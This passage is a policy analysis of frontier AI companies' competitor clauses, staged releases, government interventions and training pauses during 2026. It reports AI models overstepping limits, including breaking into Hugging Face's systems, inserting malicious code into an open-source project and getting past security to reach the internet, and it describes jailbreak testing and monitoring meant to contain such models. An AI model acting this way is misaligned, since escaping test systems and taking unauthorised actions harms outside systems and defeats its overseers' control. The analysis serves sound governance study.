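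Anthropic still has to maintain its ASL-3 protections or something stronger. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the danger from all its models. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution to the total is small.

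If Anthropic concludes that the industry's total risk is high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, its report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

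An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer has 30 days to comment, but the board and the trust don't have to wait for the review. So after the rival's release, Anthropic has to justify its decision to proceed, largely to people it works with.

A rival's release changes even less for a model below the highly capable standard, because the first two scenarios don't apply either before or after the release. Most staged releases in recent years involved such models, so Appendix A is a poor guide to whether Anthropic would shorten an ordinary vetted-partner stage. The appendix leaves that choice to the company. Since April 2026, the appendix has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

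### Criticism and replies

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus said OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

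OpenAI's conditions partly address this concern. A company that wanted to lower its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival would not promise to announce the change and remain more protective. But the biology example above shows how far a company could lower its safeguards while keeping that promise. If other companies had the same clause, the whole industry could end up only slightly more careful than its least careful member.

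A more basic objection is that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and competition is a major reason it becomes hard. A commitment that lapses under competition restrains a company mainly when the company would have been careful anyway. This objection is stronger against Anthropic's lead clause than against OpenAI's permission clause. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when the company stops believing it has a significant lead, whereas OpenAI must confirm what its rival has done and judge the effect on overall risk.

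Defenders reply that keeping the promise could make the world less safe. Whether they are right depends on how much a careful company achieves by staying at the frontier. Suppose a pause would prevent 2 units of expected harm from the company's own models, but would forfeit safety research and influence on regulation that would have prevented 3 units of harm from everyone else's models. The pause would then increase total expected harm by 1 unit. If the research and influence would have prevented only 1 unit, the pause would reduce total expected harm by 1 unit.

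Nobody has a reliable estimate of that influence, and a company is likely to overrate its own. A pause could even increase it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic considers the danger serious, and could push others to solve the collective action problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention. Caution can also benefit a company commercially. Williams and colleagues mention customers who will pay for a company they trust, an advantage when regulation arrives, and protection for its reputation after an accident.

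Williams and Freund disliked the February change at first, mainly because dropping the implied pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also reported that some people had lost trust in the company because they had taken the old commitment as binding. Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the change more closely, since they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause and the 2024 footnote had already made its commitments conditional.

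One analysis compared three choices open to Anthropic. The company could keep its safety promise and fall behind its rivals when the promise applied. It could keep the promise on paper and use a footnote to escape it, which would give it an incentive to argue that any added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. The analysis favored the third choice, as long as the company added other forms of accountability.

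The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that RAND's Security Level 5, the highest security standard, isn't currently achievable. If he's right, a company can't usefully promise to meet it.

These are good reasons for an honest policy, but an honest policy could include more unconditional duties. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Neither promise would put it far behind a careless rival. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, which is the obvious solution to such a problem. Karnofsky considered sufficient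 regulation unlikely, and Williams and Freund accept that the political climate makes it difficult.

They still worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments without adding anything in return. Many of these companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could copy its retreat as well.

### Outside scoring and the EU code

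Competitor clauses loosen safety frameworks that are often already weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that warned of companies collectively weakening standards, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

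Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Without one, a company applying these clauses has no agreed way to decide whether a change has "meaningfully" increased total risk. However, the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy may still be careful in practice.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, partly allows comparisons with competitors. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, such as those against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security measures, such as those against theft. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as permitting companies to judge security risks relative to open models, but found it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks.

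The distinction makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is openly available, but releasing a second unprotected model can still reach people who would never have used the first. The allowance also refers to open models, so it does not obviously support a company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's hosted model has poor filters.

OpenAI covers these legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which addresses the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. Under this framework, a single incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Its rules for accepting risk say that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy it without further measures, and they contain no exception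 for a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would presumably still have to satisfy these rules if it used its competitor clause.

### Whether any company has used a clause

No company is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. OpenAI had an opportunity to do so in 2026, when it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced no adjustment because of a competitor and justified the coming release by the strength of the company's own safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to improve those safeguards, and it planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first.

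This is good evidence about OpenAI, which has promised to announce any use of its clause, but weaker evidence about the others. Some companies, such as Meta, compare their model with their rivals' when they set the threshold. If the model then doesn't count as critical, the company may never need to lower a safeguard.

A company can also rewrite its policy instead of formally using the exception clause. Anthropic did this in February 2026, weakening its commitment to future safeguards.

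OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the most dangerous levels described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter practices, with more monitoring and security during training, but does not mention the competitor clause. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to turn its new training practices into rules, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

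## Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

Astra was one of several models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026, a year in which the two companies were often only months apart. If a close rival makes staged deployment pointless, both should have shortened their stages or dropped them. These were the main events:

| Date | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only | Anthropic |
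| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes both models offline | US government |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to approved partners only | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | US government and Anthropic |
| August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and slows work on Astra | OpenAI |
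| 1 September | Anthropic reveals that it had paused some training for several weeks | Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals a pause in general releases and delays training its next model | Anthropic |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plan to offer this model to the public. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were to use the model for defence, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

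Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to start repairs before then. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to try new ones on a less capable Opus model first.

The model was a large step up from its predecessor. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes a test in which Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. He located the recent fix in OpenBSD's public records, next to code of that age.

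No rival's model was close to Mythos Preview in April, so the restriction is a weak test of whether staged deployment survives competition. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming test, and the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 75.1%. The same article compares the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and says it has elements of a publicity stunt. It argues that a company with a leading model has little to lose by creating a buzz while preparing a commercial version.

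Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. He cited people who maintain widely used software and have no stake in Anthropic's sales. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good.

### What the partners did with the time

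Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, which is good outside evidence that the capability was real.

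Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in them. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 (62%) were that serious. If the rest are similar, the true total is almost 3,900. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

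The count of patches was early. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and some don't announce their fixes. But the count shows that a head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws during it. Suppose there are 3,900 serious flaws, maintainers fix 50 a week, and attackers get a comparable model after 26 weeks. Maintainers will have fixed 1,300 flaws by then, leaving 2,600. Doubling the delay to 52 weeks would leave 1,300, and so would helping maintainers fix 100 a week for the original 26 weeks.

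Wide access to a weaker model, Opus 4.7, also helped defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool for business customers, they used the model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It didn't break down the total by severity, so many of the flaws may have been minor.

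In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The prospect of rival models thus led Anthropic to widen the vetted-partner stage. This makes sense when the aim is to prepare defenders, because more of them need access at once if time is short.

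### Fable 5 and the case for better safeguards

In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company's safeguards were now robust enough.

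Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. To release the model sooner, it set the classifiers so broadly that they also catch many harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, only to the Glasswing partners.

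Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for longer than a week, which seems too short a time for a breakthrough. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of staff on the problem. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic must therefore have had a version of them on 2 June, and presumably had not yet decided it was good enough.

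The test results give some support to that decision. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, a technique that switches off a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The UK institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic reported all of these results itself.

Anthropic did not cite a competitor's release as a reason, and no competitor had released a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already public, but in May Mythos Preview scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well a model develops attacks. Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, though its model also came out ahead in the UK institute's results. GLM-5.2 did not come out until a week after Fable 5 and was weaker at cyber tasks by CAISI's measurements.

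Competition could still have hurried the launch, because Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon and a leader earns the most before that happens. Anthropic also had financial reasons to release the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", but did not say why it was in a hurry. The evidence is consistent with a release explained by better safeguards and commercial pressure, but not with the claim that Anthropic gave up on caution because a rival had already released the same capability.

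The release ended the vetted-partner stage for all but the most dangerous uses. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that OpenAI similarly gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. By October, Anthropic had turned its temporary vetted-partner stage for cybersecurity into a standing programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

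### The government takes Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

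The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied that this added nothing to what was already available. It tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says all eight could produce the same demonstration.

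Here Anthropic applied the marginal-risk argument to one technique instead of a whole model. The narrower argument is much stronger because anyone can repeat the test with the same flaw and the same models. There could still have been a more serious jailbreak that nobody had found.

Anthropic then proposed an industry scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, based partly on how much they add to what attackers can already do with existing tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, helping someone find a certain flaw before its public disclosure would have counted as a major gain for attackers, but the same help now counts as no gain because scanners and other models can find the flaw too. The rating is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if it were used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, it would have the same weakness as any baseline that rises with each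 rival's model.

The government didn't immediately accept this argument as enough to restore access. Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

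Z.ai released the open weights of GLM-5.2 during those 19 days, but the government waited another two weeks, until Anthropic had a new classifier, to restore access to Fable 5. This timing suggests that the safeguards and the negotiations around them led to the decision, though officials may also have considered competition.

Some observers doubted that security was the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for some purposes. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk over that dispute.

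### GPT-5.6 and a stage set by the state

The government's treatment of OpenAI weakens that explanation. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treats the limits on GPT-5.6 as an answer to whether officials had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. It accepted this as the best route to wider access, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Still, Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were using, while OpenAI only had to start with a narrower release.

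An executive order of 2 June had created the basis for such reviews. It told agencies to set a classified threshold for "covered frontier models". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) explains that developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. For developers that take part, this adds a stage before release to vetted partners.

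The arrangement is formally voluntary. Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from Congress. But the June withdrawal had already shown that the government could use export controls against a company whose release it disliked. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in effect made approval compulsory.

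The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A developer can hardly plan a staged release around a threshold it may not be allowed to see, and outsiders can't tell whether a delay was the company's choice.

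If the government requires every American developer to wait 30 days, OpenAI and Anthropic don't lose customers to each other by waiting. But Chinese developers don't have to wait, and RANE warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The June episodes were too short to test this. An American bank that lost Fable 5 for 19 days could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and would probably not have moved its systems to GLM-5.2.

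### The pauses of late summer

The next delays affected internal use and training, which come before public release. In July several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it improved its monitoring and made its research systems harder to escape. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI announced this on 18 August and estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored.

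On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, as its safety framework required. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily. The delay was therefore OpenAI's own decision, unlike the restricted release of GPT-5.6.

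Anthropic had also slowed down. After its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, it paused the riskiest types of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped outside cyber tests of those models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by 1 September, when Anthropic disclosed the pause. The UK institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

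These pauses fit the earlier decision rule, because a rival's release does not stop OpenAI's models from breaking out of OpenAI's test systems. The incidents had also made waiting more useful, since each company now had direct evidence of what could go wrong.

The pauses may have other explanations. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. Semafor offered a commercial reason, that a company with unreliable products won't last long. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Any of these could have contributed, but the measures OpenAI and Anthropic took, such as cutting research systems off from the internet, closely match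 the incidents.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic may even have encouraged caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that they lost customers. OpenAI announced its pause two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own, so it had no public assurance that its closest rival was also pausing.

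Critics objected that the companies could end these pauses whenever they liked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

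In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against other people's AI, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On this argument, a rival's progress is a reason to train the next model sooner, even if its public release comes later. That same month, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

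### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which some headlines treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements.

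The six-week delay applies to pretraining for Anthropic's next generation, which Anthropic moved from November to January at the earliest. It wants to protect the future model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The pause in releases has no fixed end date and will last until the classifiers are good enough.

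Both decisions are better evidence about close competition than the April restriction is. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore accepted a delay that he believed would erase much of Anthropic's lead, when the company's own policy on competitors would not have forced it to wait for long, if at all. Unlike the summer pauses, the training delay did not follow an accident, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

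Limiting employees' access and delaying pretraining also partly address the earlier worry that a company's secret models get further ahead of what the public can use while the public waits for a release.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out an internal waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Constantin notes that only weeks earlier, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

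A 14-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one would probably slow progress only slightly. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days and can't start on the next one without the last one's help. The wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, about 16% longer. In practice, researchers could keep working with older models during those two weeks, so the slowdown would be smaller. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help advance the next. A 90-day wait would double the cycle in this example.

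The two-week wait could matter more for testing. If evaluators find a serious fault on day 10, the model will not yet have influenced the design of its successor. They would not catch a fault in time if finding it took two months. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

### How investors, critics and other companies reacted

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, which weakens the claim that a public company can't afford to wait. But one morning's price is poor evidence of why they bought. Some may have been betting on rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.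 Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown.

The delay also cost Anthropic no immediate sales, since customers could still use its existing models. Any lost sales would come months later, if its next generation of models arrived after a rival's. Pausing releases that were nearly ready probably cost more in the short term.

People worried about AI safety were less impressed than investors. In November more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some of the company's critics were safety researchers who had recently broken with it.

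They disagree partly about Anthropic's theory of how competition works. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practice attracts staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

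Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to lead makes others race too, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify racing. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also raise other companies' standards, though by less. If the difference in influence is small, Anthropic could wait longer than six weeks and lose little influence. Nobody has measured that difference. Amodei's main evidence is his experience with recruits, whom he asks to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

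OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal instead of a matching delay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and for shared safety standards, according to Lotz. Other developers' announcements that week suggested faster development. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reported, and on 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo.

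Neither announcement shows whether Google or Amazon was holding back something stronger. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the open letter in the summer, but their signatures do not commit either company to a delay. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that two close competitors can keep or add stages, at least for some weeks, but they are not evidence that Google, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers did the same.

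## Ways to keep stages in place when rivals release

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without any promise that its rivals would wait too. Few companies can do that for long, because a company that waits alone loses customers to those that don't. Suppose that companies A and B have each planned a two-month stage with vetted partners, and each can keep the stage or skip it. The table gives an invented value for each outcome, with A's first:

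| | B keeps its stage | B skips its stage |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its stage | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A skips its stage | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its stage, A gets 5 by keeping its own and 4 by skipping it. If B skips, A gets 1 by keeping its stage and 2 by skipping it. The situation is stable whether both keep their stages or both skip them, because neither company gains by switching alone. Both companies prefer the outcome in which they keep their stages. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

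A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B will wait. A expects 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from waiting and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from skipping, so it should wait if *p* is above 50%.

### What makes waiting the better choice

A will wait if it is confident enough that B will wait too. If A puts the probability of B waiting, *p*, at 40%, its expected payoff is 2.6 from waiting and 2.8 from skipping the stage, so it skips. If an inspector's report raises *p* to 70%, the payoffs become 3.8 from waiting and 3.4 from skipping, so A waits.

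A penalty for skipping stages also helps. If the penalty is 0.5, waiting is worthwhile for A with only a 25% chance that B will wait too. If it is more than 1, A should wait whatever B does.

A smaller advantage from going first would also make companies more willing to wait. If customers switched more slowly, a company that skipped alone might get 3 instead of 4, and the one that waited might get 1.5 instead of 1. A would then wait if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that B would wait too.

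But if going first alone were worth 6, A would skip even if it were certain that B would wait, so assurance would be useless without a penalty for skipping or a smaller prize for going first. Nobody knows which set of numbers better fits OpenAI and Anthropic. Their pauses in 2026 suggest that both see some value in waiting, though the pauses were short.

### Agreements among companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that leading AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly the top left corner of the table. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman agreed within a day and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

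Public agreement of this kind gives rivals little assurance, because even a company that secretly plans to skip its stage has a reason to call for waiting. It gets 4 if its rival waits and 2 if its rival rushes.

A binding agreement would be more convincing, but competition law is an obstacle. Two competitors that agree to delay their products are limiting supply as a cartel does, even if their motive is safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Officials would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them.

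A US waiver would not be enough for companies that also sell in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU stopped in 2004 granting exemptions for individual agreements. Since then it has written only one soft safe harbour for standards that competitors set together, which covers sustainability.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, since companies that discuss when a launch would be safe also learn one another's launch dates, and could use them to protect prices or shut out newcomers. Companies can usefully share new jailbreaks and test methods without that risk, but keeping the stages in place would require an agreement on timing, the form of cooperation that most resembles a cartel. A government could avoid the problem by setting the timing itself.

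OpenAI's proposal is about capability more than timing. In September, Altman said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). On 30 November, he and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

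A shared ceiling would reduce the advantage of being first, because a company that reached it early would have to stop there while its rivals caught up. Below the ceiling, though, a company could still skip its vetted-partner stage. OpenAI also still favours competition, which its *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

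### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Amodei's September plan also called for evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and has since begun working with them. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

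An evaluator inside the company could confirm that only the named partners have access to a model, and that the company has finished its tests before it moves to the next stage. But the evaluator has to report while the stage is still running, because a report three months after the launch can't reassure a rival that must decide this week.

An evaluator that works inside two competing companies could also create a legal problem if it tells each about the other's launch plans, because the companies could then coordinate in ways that competition law forbids. The evaluator could avoid most of this risk by reporting only whether each company is following the plan it has already published.

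Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. In the table, evaluators raise *p* but add no penalty for rushing. That is enough if both companies prefer to wait together, but not if going first alone is worth 6. Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism, since he wants governments to require evaluators at other leading companies.

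On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. Its text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". It asks for four layers of control:

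1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

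None of the four layers includes a waiting period or an order of release, so a company could satisfy them all and still give a new model to everyone on the first day. The layers would make it more awkward for a chief executive to end a stage early, because the board committee would have the auditors' reports. But they don't provide for reports to competitors, so they give a rival little of the assurance it needs.

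The accord also has no penalty for violations. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. But a president's signature does not by itself exempt those meetings from competition law.

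The agreement also has few signatories, and domestic developers can stay outside it as well as foreign ones. Amazon did not sign, and two months later it published the weights of Ergo.

### Laws that apply to every developer

A law can penalise rushing, so a company no longer needs to trust its rivals' intentions. In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the models.

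The government could also block a public release, internal use or training if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Anthropic had experienced something close to that in June, when it had to withdraw Fable 5. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

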